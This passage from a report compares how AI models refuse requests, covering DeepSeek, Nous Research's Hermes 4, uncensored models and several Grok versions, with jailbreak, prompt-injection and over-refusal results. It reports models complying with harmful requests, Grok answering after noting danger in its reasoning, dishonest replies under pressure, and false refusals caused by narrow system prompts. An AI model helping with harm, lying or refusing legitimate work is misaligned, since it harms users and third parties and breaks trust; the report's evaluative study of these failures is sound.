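
These results seem inconsistent with DeepSeek's account of its hosted service. DeepSeek reported that, with risk controls, R1 gave unsafe replies to 4.3% of jailbreak attempts, yet Struppek and colleagues got past V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time through the company's own API. Either the API lacks those controls or they don't work against these attacks. A business that buys access from DeepSeek can't count on the protection the company measured for R1.

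CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a rival Chinese model, also included V4 as a comparison model. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding safeguards, while the American models had their filters on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American models. V4 may thus refuse an overt request for a biological weapon and still answer questions that American services block. Whether that is a fault depends on the questions, because many sensitive biology questions have legitimate uses. CAISI graded whether the models complied and in how much detail, but not whether their answers were accurate.

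### The exception for Chinese politics

A model that rarely refuses questions on one subject may refuse more often on another. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of them and the Western models 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies. By contrast, R1 rejected under 6% of DeepSeek's own risky questions. DeepSeek's models may also answer political questions with the official line instead of refusing. CAISI found that R1-0528's answers in Chinese aligned with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, and called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Models from other countries also refuse political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked ten models, eight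 of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average they refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't.

### Why R1 refused so little

The comparison between R1 and V3 is the best evidence that reasoning training weakened refusals, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 gave unsafe replies to 25% of direct questions, compared with 18% for V3, and gave more than twice as many as V3 under jailbreaks. With this many questions, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found that R1 models gave more help with malicious requests than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that distillation reduced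 the original models' safety in every test.

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on mathematics, programming and logic problems, and rewarded the model for correct answers. A refusal never earns a reward on such problems, so this training could plausibly teach a model to attempt whatever it is asked. But R1 and V3 differ in other parts of their training too, so comparing the finished models can't show whether this training is the cause. Safety scores from each stage of R1's training would help, but the scores DeepSeek published for five stages cover only knowledge, instruction following, programming and mathematics.

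Cisco also suggested that R1's training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have compromised its safety. Its results give little support to a general rule that reasoning training makes models less safe. o1, another reasoning model, resisted the attacks best, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Reasoning training may well make a model less likely to refuse, but a developer can evidently compensate for that.

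DeepSeek probably did too little to make up for it. For R1's safety training, it trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, then used that model to score R1's full replies, including the reasoning, during reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that longer training of this kind risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* says R1's harmful answers are unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training".

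It is hard to judge whether 106,000 prompts is a small number by industry standards without comparable figures for o1 or Claude. Retraining offers more direct evidence. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it fits Kim and Kim's finding that a small amount of extra training made a Mistral model refuse most harmful requests. If further training can restore R1's refusals, its ability to reason does not prevent them.

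Differences in legal duties explain the political exception much better than they explain R1's answers about crime. Lawfare notes that Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CEIAS reports that services must register with the country's internet regulator before they launch. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrows on less sensitive political questions, and *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* takes this as a sign that technology and markets can't fully explain the gap. The legal duties apply to services, which might be why DeepSeek put so much of its protection into the hosted version, though the company has not given that reason.

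There is no obvious legal reason for DeepSeek to have released weights that help with malware. The political patterns appeared even when CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the model learned them in training, whether or not DeepSeek intended it. Training can therefore make a DeepSeek model avoid a subject without any outside filter, and V4 Pro's refusals of direct requests suggest that DeepSeek has since used training more for this purpose.

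## Hermes 4 and other models sold as refusing less

Unlike DeepSeek, Nous Research treats a low refusal rate as a selling point. The model card for *Hermes 4 14B*, its smallest Hermes 4 model, lists "reduced refusal rates" among the improvements over Hermes 3 and describes the model as "aligned to you".

Nous released Hermes 4 in August 2025 as three models that anyone can download. It made them by retraining the 405-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

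### What Nous means by neutral alignment

Nous calls its models "neutrally aligned". *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) says the training data strongly encourage the model to follow the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," it says. The report argues that a language model can do very little by itself and that people give it power over the outside world by building software around it, so guardrails belong in that software.

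This is close to the position of Mistral's Arthur Mensch, and it works better for some harms than for others. A bank can stop a chatbot from transferring money without changing the model. But if the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a poison, someone running the weights at home has no surrounding software to block it. The word "neutral" also describes only how a model treats the people who give it instructions. A model that serves a novelist and a fraudster equally well still favours the fraudster over the fraudster's victims.

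Hermes 4 does have an advantage for the novelist. It tended to stay in character when Nous gave several models fictional and role-play prompts, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently added disclaimers about being an AI. Nous sells Hermes 4 and its comparisons were informal, so they don't show how common the difference is.

If Hermes follows its system prompt as closely as Nous says, an operator should be able to make it refuse dangerous requests by telling it to. Mistral's safety prompt achieved this but also caused many more false refusals. Nous's case for putting guardrails outside the model depends on how well such a prompt works, but Nous reports no test of one for Hermes 4.

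### How Nous chose the training data

For Hermes 3, Nous collected existing instruction data, generated more, and then removed refusals and badly formatted replies. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nous kept a significant portion of this data and added much more, for a total of about 5 million examples.

A program called DataForge produced many of the new examples. It takes a passage from the web and rewrites it as another kind of text, for example turning an encyclopedia article into a rap song. A model then writes a task based on the new text, and another model answers it. A judge model grades the answer, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone, and the program discards examples that keep failing. For many reasoning tasks, Nous instead kept only answers that passed an automatic check, such as whether the output had the required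 format, and a refusal would fail almost any check of this kind.

xAI trains recent Grok models on examples that teach them which requests to decline. Teknium and colleagues describe no such examples for Hermes 4, but it still refuses some requests. It may have inherited this behavior from its starting weights or from the models that wrote its training answers.

### The Nous refusal test

Nous measures refusals with its own test, RefusalBench, which is unrelated to the 2026 biology benchmark of the same name. Teknium and colleagues identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

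A model earns credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three, which are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The table gives average scores over five runs, including a later model's result from Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B*.

| Model | Score on the Nous refusal test |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 36B, reasoning off | 74.6 |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning on | 74.3 |
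| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning on | 59.5 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning on | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning off | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 42.2 |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning off | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 405B beat Grok 4 by the equivalent of about ten prompts, so a different choice of prompts might have reversed their order. The gap between either model and those from OpenAI and Anthropic is much too large to be reversed this way. Nous announced that Hermes 4.3 had beaten the company's previous best score of 59.5, but the small Hermes 4 model had already scored 74.3 by Nous's own figures.

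Users can switch Hermes 4's reasoning on and off, and all three sizes scored higher with it on. The 14B model gained 34 points. Both modes use the same weights, whereas R1 and V3 have different weights, so reasoning before answering seems to reduce refusals in Hermes 4. However, Hermes 4.3 scored slightly lower with reasoning on.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 on Nous's test, despite its reputation for answering nearly anything. The testing methods may explain this, since Nous asked its questions directly and CAISI used a jailbreak.

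### Why the score cannot show good judgement

The Nous refusal test has no harmless control questions, and Nous does not say which prompts in the 29 ordinary categories deserve an answer. A model earns the same credit for answering a request whether leading models refuse it because it is dangerous or because they are too cautious.

Suppose the 166 prompts are spread about evenly across the categories, with 150 in the 29 ordinary ones and 16 in the other three. Suppose also that half of the 150 are harmless and half harmful. Four invented models would then score as follows.

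| Model | Harmless answered (of 75) | Harmful answered (of 75) | Refused in the three special categories (of 16) | Score | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 75 | 0 | 16 | 54.8 | 1.00 |
| Reversed judgement | 0 | 75 | 16 | 54.8 | −0.82 |
| Answers everything | 75 | 75 | 0 | 90.4 | 0.00 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 16 | 9.6 | 0.00 |

A model with perfect judgement gets the same score as one that answers only the harmful half of the ordinary prompts, and a model that answers everything scores higher than both. Hermes 4 405B's score of 57.1 therefore can't show whether its judgement is excellent or terrible. Excellent judgement seems unlikely, since Nous filtered refusals out of part of the model's training data and describes no training in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

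The three special categories don't fix this, because they probably make up only about a tenth of the score. They also may not measure good behaviour well, because the best reply to someone considering suicide is often a sympathetic one that suggests where to find help, and a judge that checks for refusals might not count that as a refusal. That could explain why gpt-oss-120b scored below the 9.6 points that a model refusing everything would get in the example, but so could an uneven spread of prompts.

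Nous Research's model card for Hermes 4.3 labels the scores "% of Questions Answered", which is wrong for the categories in which refusing earns credit. But Nous publishes the replies behind its scores, and in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* it promises the full set of responses and scorings for that model. An outside researcher could label each prompt as harmful or harmless and calculate a harmful compliance rate. Measuring the false refusal rate in ordinary use would still require new questions, because Nous picked its prompts from categories that other models refuse.

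### What happened to general ability

The fairest comparisons are between Hermes models and official chat models built on the same base. Hermes 3 405B beat Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 405B on nine benchmarks and lost on eight. It trailed most on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, scoring 54% to Meta's 64%.

Hermes 4 14B did worse against Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. With reasoning on, Qwen's model was ahead on 15 of the 17 benchmarks other than the Nous refusal test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 78% to Hermes's 55%. Nous advertises how well its models follow instructions, but Hermes scored 75% to Qwen's 92% on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about things like format.

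Nous, Meta and Alibaba used different training data and methods, and any of those differences could explain the results, so they don't show that refusing less makes a model less capable.

### Models sold as uncensored

Other groups go further than Nous and modify models to refuse almost nothing. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned one such model based on Mistral Small. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a catalogue page for the model, advertises that it removes the "default safety and alignment layers" found in mainstream assistants. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the model reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. A buyer can't tell whether that means it rarely refuses harmless requests or rarely refuses harmful ones without knowing which kind were tested.

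*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. If every reply was either a refusal or a harmful answer, the modified models' average Youden's J could be at most 0.20, even if they never refused a harmless request. The unmodified models would have to refuse about 61% of harmless requests to score that low.

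Removing a model's refusals leaves its dangerous knowledge largely intact. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares original Llama 3 models with versions stripped of their safeguards. The originals typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the stripped versions with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Larger models scored higher on that test, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, so the same loss of refusals matters more in a larger model.

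Not everyone who wants such a model intends harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Still, the models have alarmed politicians. After a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, the Republican Andy Ogles said that people could use software from "the black market" to build weapons of mass destruction. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that anyone can download these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets.

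### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

A developer can also remove refusals on only one subject. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers the political questions the original avoided. Perplexity retrained it on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The reason was partly practical. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* explained that because R1 avoided discussing Taiwan, for example, it might not answer a question about how an invasion would affect Nvidia's share price.

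*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 recited an official Chinese position in reply to 97% of them and openly refused the other 3%. R1 1776, the retrained version, did neither on any of the questions.

R1 1776's answers were not always right. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer the questions, then asked two OpenAI models which version's answer was more accurate for a sample of 600. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which GPT-4.1 identified as false. These comparisons don't show how often either model was wrong, and the researchers had an interest in the result because they were promoting their own way of getting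 R1 to answer. But removing refusals only partly solves the problem if the model then gives false answers, which a refusal rate would not reveal.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning, but the card gives no results for harmful requests. Microsoft compared R1 and R1 1776 with MAI-DS-R1, its own retrained version of R1, which GitHub (2025) added to its model catalogue that April. Microsoft trained its version on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples about safety and when not to comply.

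According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model answered 99.3% of about 3,300 prompts on subjects that R1 had blocked. R1 1776 answered the same share, but Microsoft rated its own model's answers as more relevant. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776. It also matched R1 on general knowledge and reasoning, while R1 1776 had become significantly worse than R1 at mathematics problems in Chinese.

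Microsoft thus reduced both harmful compliance and one kind of false refusal, with no apparent loss of ability. The political questions were easy to separate from the harmful ones, which probably helped. Microsoft reports no results on harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, so the added safety training may have caused new false refusals there.

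## Grok from its 2023 launch to Grok 4

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot with live access to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Like Nous Research, xAI first marketed its model as willing to answer what others wouldn't, promising in *Announcing Grok* (2023) that it would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". By August 2025, xAI was reporting that Grok 4 refused practically every harmful request in the company's own tests. Outside testers had found almost the opposite a month earlier, and the system prompt seems to explain much of the difference.

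### From spicy questions to truth-seeking

xAI did not explain what it meant by "spicy". The word could cover a rude joke, a political argument or a request for a drug recipe. In the same post, xAI said that it wanted to empower its users "subject to the law" and that it would work towards safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The company thus wanted few false refusals and also little harmful compliance, at least of the most dangerous kind, but it published no measurement of either. Its test results covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

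According to a ChatGPT response reported by Fortune (2023), the chatbot would not answer questions about political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories or "nonsensical content". A chatbot's description of its own rules isn't reliable, but the list suggests that xAI could have kept its promise without helping criminals.

When Grok-2 began offering image generation in August 2024, Fortune (2024) found the tool's limits hard to predict. Grok produced pictures of Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, but did not produce one of Kamala Harris in handcuffs. It effectively refused requests for a nude picture of Taylor Swift by returning a clothed one.

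By February 2025, xAI's promise had changed. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) no longer mentioned questions that other systems reject, and was mostly about reasoning and a search agent built to "relentlessly seek the truth". Musk said in a livestream that Grok 3 sought the truth even when it was "at odds with what is politically correct", according to heise online's *xAI releases Grok 3*. He also called the model "based", slang for speaking one's mind whatever others think. However, Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) reported that in early testing Grok 3 answered provocative prompts much as its predecessors and rivals did, though it was sometimes more willing to present both sides. Musk was still calling Grok "maximally truth-seeking" when version 4.5 came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

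The newer slogan is about what Grok says in its answers, not which requests it accepts. A model can be blunt about politics and still refuse every request for help with weapons, so the marketing was never a good indicator of how often Grok complies with harmful requests.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to users on X. According to PolitiFact, the new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler and making antisemitic comments, for which xAI apologised. The edit concerned politics rather than refusals, and PolitiFact also blames Grok's training material, but the episode suggests that a few lines in the prompt could change Grok's behaviour a great deal.

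### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 that same week, on 9 July, without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a major model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had made a commitment on this subject at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Along with other developers, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

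Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Google and OpenAI had also published safety reports late, but Marks wrote that they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings, according to Futurism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

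Even if Hendrycks was right, he had answered only part of the criticism. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model knows enough to help with a biological weapon, for example, but not whether it will refuse to help.

### Outside tests

Futurism reported that an anonymous researcher on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, had concluded that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails". The researcher had asked for help with chemical weapons, drugs and terrorist propaganda, often adding only that the request was for educational purposes. Grok often identified a request as dangerous in its visible reasoning and then answered it anyway. The researcher gave a few selected examples and no failure rate, so the examples show that Grok 4 could fail badly with little effort from the user, but not how often it did.

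A few days after Grok 4's release, SplxAI, a company that tests and protects AI systems, published test results in *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025). The company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one strengthened by SplxAI's software. It scored the model out of 100 for security (resisting data leaks and hostile instructions), safety, and business alignment (keeping to the job the operator had set).

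| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, strengthened prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

SplxAI sells the software that strengthened the prompt, so it has an interest in showing that prompts matter. But nearly all the improvement in safety came from the basic prompt, which anyone could write without SplxAI. GPT-4o also did badly without a prompt, so the attacks must have been fairly effective in general, though Grok 4 resisted almost none of them.

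SplxAI got the score of 98.81 with a system prompt it wrote for a finance chatbot. If such a prompt tells the model to discuss only finance, the model will refuse requests for cake recipes as well as requests for help making a bomb. SplxAI reports no test of harmless requests, so the high score could reflect either good judgement or a restriction to one topic.

Microsoft's verdict deserves more weight because Microsoft was selling access to the model and had little reason to exaggerate its risks. Microsoft states on its catalogue page that its own evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure Direct, its service for models that it sells itself. Grok 4 carried a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft also warns that its content filter may miss some kinds of harm that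 Grok 4 can produce, and advises customers to run their own tests first. Microsoft does not specify there whether it tested the model with xAI's refusal policy in the system prompt, which could change the result considerably.

### The August model card and Grok 4 Fast

xAI published its safety report on 20 August, six weeks after the release. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI admits that previous generations of Grok showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". They were also easy to hijack with instructions planted in the material they read. xAI gives no figures for the older models, so nobody can tell from the card how much Grok 4 improved on them.

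The same document reports that Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web app on a test of practical virology, on which human experts score about 22%. This level of capability had made refusals more important.

xAI's main remedy was to put its basic refusal policy, which covers requests with clear intent to cause severe harm, into the system prompt, together with a warning about jailbreaks. xAI observed the model reasoning through this text before it answered, and credits that reasoning with making refusals both more frequent on harmful requests and more precise. It also added input filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

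To test the result, xAI used thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, which it wrote and then translated into several languages. Another model judged whether Grok refused. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks placed in either the user's message or the system message, which API customers can write. To test Grok as an agent, xAI used AgentHarm, without jailbreaks, and AgentDojo, which measures how often planted instructions hijack a model.

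In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that can answer with or without reasoning. This time xAI trained the model on examples of correct refusals and placed a fixed safety text before every API conversation. The table gives both models' results as shares, so 0.14 means 14%.

| Test | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, web app | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
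| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, jailbreak in user message | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, jailbreak in system message | 0.01 | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AgentHarm requests answered | 0.14 | not reported | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 0.02 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A reported rate of 0.00 does not rule out a few failures, since 14 harmful answers to 3,000 requests would still round to 0.00. A more serious limitation is that xAI tested a set of jailbreaks it had already chosen, whereas Cisco's program kept searching for a wording that worked on DeepSeek's R1. A model with a low answer rate on fixed jailbreaks could still have a much higher one against a persistent attacker.

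The requests also match the policy suspiciously well, because each one states a criminal purpose, which is what Grok is supposed to look for under the policy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It stopped soon afterwards. The new safeguards may not have reached every user yet, or a policy about intent may have failed to cover a request that stated no purpose. In either case, an answer rate of zero on xAI's test did not mean that Grok 4 would refuse an obviously dangerous question.

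Grok 4 did much worse on AgentHarm, where it complied with about one request in seven. xAI does not explain why. Some of the benchmark's tasks may fall outside a policy that covers only severe harm, or the model may be worse at recognizing harm when it is carrying out a task with tools. Grok 4 Fast's lower rate of 8% is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the refusal examples worked, because the two models differ in other ways. The improvement also amounts to only six or seven tasks if xAI ran just the 110 basic ones.

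Results for the next version suggest that xAI's own test was easy. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67% on standard safety benchmarks in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), while the other four language models scored between 80% and 92%.

### What a policy in the prompt can guarantee

A developer that puts its refusal policy in the system prompt can correct the policy in an afternoon without retraining the model, and can describe exceptions in ordinary language. Outsiders can also read the policy if the developer publishes the prompt, as xAI does for its consumer products. SplxAI's results suggest that Grok 4 usually follows such instructions very well.

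The prompt cannot guarantee a refusal, because the model has to interpret the policy and then follow it. xAI does not report how often either model answered harmful requests without the policy, so its cards don't show how much the prompt contributed. It does report a similar comparison for honesty. On a benchmark that pressures models to lie, xAI found that an instruction to answer truthfully cut Grok 4 Fast's rate of dishonest replies from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off. Refusing may well be easier than staying honest under pressure, especially for a model trained on examples of refusals. But the comparison fits xAI's explanation that the prompt works because the model reasons about it, and it suggests that prompts may do less for models that answer immediately.

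Mistral's experience is another reason for caution about Grok 4's zero, because both companies wrote their own test questions. Mistral's safety prompt worked perfectly on the company's questions but less well on XSTest, where it also caused many false refusals. Grok 4 is far more capable than Mistral 7B and would probably do better on both counts.

A prompt also protects only the conversations that include it. Customers cannot remove the fixed text in Grok 4 Fast's API, but another company hosting the model would have to add it. That is a good reason for xAI to have trained the model on refusal examples as well.

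For biological and chemical weapons, xAI backs up its refusal policy with the filters, which can block requests the model would have answered. For cyberattacks it relies on the refusal policy alone, on the grounds that its models are still much worse than professional hackers at carrying out complete attacks, a justification that will stop holding as the models improve.

In its risk management framework, published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, xAI (2025) claims that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". This is hard to reconcile with its admission about earlier Groks or with SplxAI's results, although those results came from attacks rather than plain requests.

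### The missing false refusal rate

Neither card gives a false refusal rate. xAI writes that Grok 4 refuses only requests with a clear intent to do harm, which amounts to claiming a false refusal rate of about zero, but it publishes no number to support this. Without that number, even an answer rate of 0.00 on harmful requests could mean a Youden's J anywhere from 0 to 1. Grok 4's fairly high score on the Nous refusal test shows that it did not refuse everything, but the false refusal rate can't be calculated from that test.

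xAI appears to have some of the necessary data. Its framework describes an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, both benign and restricted, which it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Before release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI sets no limit on how many of the benign questions a model may refuse, so a filter that blocked all of biology would pass. The Grok 4 card doesn't report results for either kind of question.

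Biology is probably where false refusals matter most for Grok. The framework restricts detailed help with growing animal-infecting pathogens in cell cultures and with measuring infectious doses, and many legitimate virologists do both. xAI says it may make exceptions for vetted users, which suggests it expects some legitimate demand. The general refusal policy should cause far fewer false refusals, since people with harmless questions rarely declare a criminal purpose, but it can miss users who hide one. xAI acknowledges in the Grok 4 card that a model often can't distinguish malicious intent from curiosity, and for most subjects it has chosen to give the user the benefit of the doubt.

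### The dispute over whether chat refusals matter

The anonymous tester's results started an argument on LessWrong about whether Grok 4's lack of refusals was dangerous. One commenter accepted that a model's capabilities matter more for safety than whether it will give out the formula for a nerve gas. But other companies' models refused such requests, and the commenter thought Grok's failure to do so showed that xAI was negligent.

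A critic of that view replied that a company can't be negligent for omitting something that has no meaningful effect. The critic was concerned with existential risk, the chance that future AI systems disempower or kill everyone, and argued that this depends almost entirely on how capable the systems are. The critic said that people can get any model to produce hideous text before its developer trains it to behave, so training it not to does little except protect the developer's brand. The critic added that a model that never refuses might even be more useful for supervising other AI systems, though the effect was probably small and could go either way.

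The best reply to this came from xAI's own documents. xAI relies on safeguards to stop Grok 4 from helping with biological or chemical weapons, and does not argue that the model knows too little to help. If those safeguards are ineffective, xAI has failed at a basic safety task that it set itself. A commenter who made this point agreed that it would have been a better sign if xAI had openly called its misuse safeguards theatre, but xAI had not. AI Lab Watch took a middle position, calling xAI's strategy for preventing misuse disappointing but much less important than its plans for keeping control of future systems.

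The two sides also disagreed about self-harm. The tester considered it the most immediate danger because a person in crisis could get instructions with hardly any effort, and thought even weak resistance from the model would make them somewhat harder to get. The critic was glad the model answered directly and doubted that the particular instructions would seriously hurt anyone.

The critic is probably right about existential risk, since a refusal to explain sarin is very weak evidence of whether a much more capable system would stay under human control. But the argument doesn't cover people who use today's models to hurt others, and Grok 4's virology scores make that risk difficult to dismiss. Someone determined to misuse a model could turn to DeepSeek's weights or a Llama model without its safeguards, so Grok's refusals matter most on subjects where it is more capable than any downloadable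 model. They may matter more for someone in crisis, who is much less likely to look for another model.

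## Grok since version 4.1: refusals trained into the model

xAI kept Grok 4's refusal policy in the system prompt, so the policy protected only the conversations that included it. The company began training refusals into the model with Grok 4 Fast, and by Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, training was its main method. In xAI's own tests, later versions of Grok refuse nearly every harmful chat request. They do much worse as agents that work through tools, and the only false refusal rate the company has published from its own tests is for cybersecurity.

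### The policy

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that Grok should refuse requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law" but still answer questions that are merely sensitive or controversial. xAI repeated the wording for Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

This wording is broader than that of xAI's 2025 framework, which covered only crimes that could severely harm others. Read literally, the broader wording requires Grok to refuse a 19-year-old American who wants a fake ID to get into a bar. It also makes the answer depend on where the user lives. Growing cannabis at home, for example, is legal in most of Canada and a crime in many other countries. xAI doesn't say whose law applies, and it hasn't published the training examples that presumably settle such cases.

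The input filters for biology and chemistry apply regardless of the user's intent. According to error rates xAI published with Grok 4.1, the filters missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and almost none for restricted chemistry. When the request contained a prompt injection, text meant to manipulate the filter, they missed 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry.

A request has to get past both the filter and the model. If the filter misses 20% of manipulated biology requests and the model answers 2% of jailbroken requests, as Grok 4.1 did with reasoning on, 0.4% of such requests would get past both, provided the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. xAI doesn't report a combined figure or how many harmless biology questions the filter blocks.

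### How xAI trained Grok 4.20

xAI trained Grok 4.1 on sample replies to harmless and harmful requests. For Grok 4.20, it first fine-tuned the model on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy before replying. If a user asks how to open a locked car, for example, the model would reason that the user has shown no intent to break the law, and would explain how. If the user adds that the car belongs to a neighbour who mustn't notice, the model would reason that the user has shown such intent, and would refuse.

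xAI calls this step similar in spirit to deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. In that method, a model receives the written policy together with a request, and writes out how the policy applies. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the reply. The trained model can apply the rules even when nobody supplies them, which is the main advantage over a policy in the system prompt. xAI doesn't say how closely it followed OpenAI's recipe.

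The company then used reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests, which can correct mistakes the examples didn't cover. It mixed real user data with synthetic data and had the model generate attacks to train against.

xAI also used techniques similar to OpenAI's "safe completions" in some domains, which it doesn't name. This kind of training rewards replies for being safe and useful, so a model can help partly instead of either helping fully or refusing. For example, a model asked about a toxic gas might explain the symptoms of exposure but not how to make the gas. Such replies are awkward to score because they partly assist and partly refuse, while xAI's judge model only classifies whether Grok assisted or refused.

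### Better in chat, worse as an agent

xAI included a correction with its results for Grok 4.1. It had discovered that its earlier model cards reported results only for English prompts, although the test set covers six languages. Grok 4's rate of zero on harmful requests therefore did not cover Arabic or Chinese. The table shows xAI's figures for three versions.

| Test | Grok 4, API | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, no reasoning | Grok 4.20 |
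|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% (English only) | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Same, jailbreak in user message | 0% (English only) | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Same, jailbreak in system message | 1% (English only) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentHarm requests answered | 14% | 14% | 4% | 30% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 2% | 5% | 1% | 33% |

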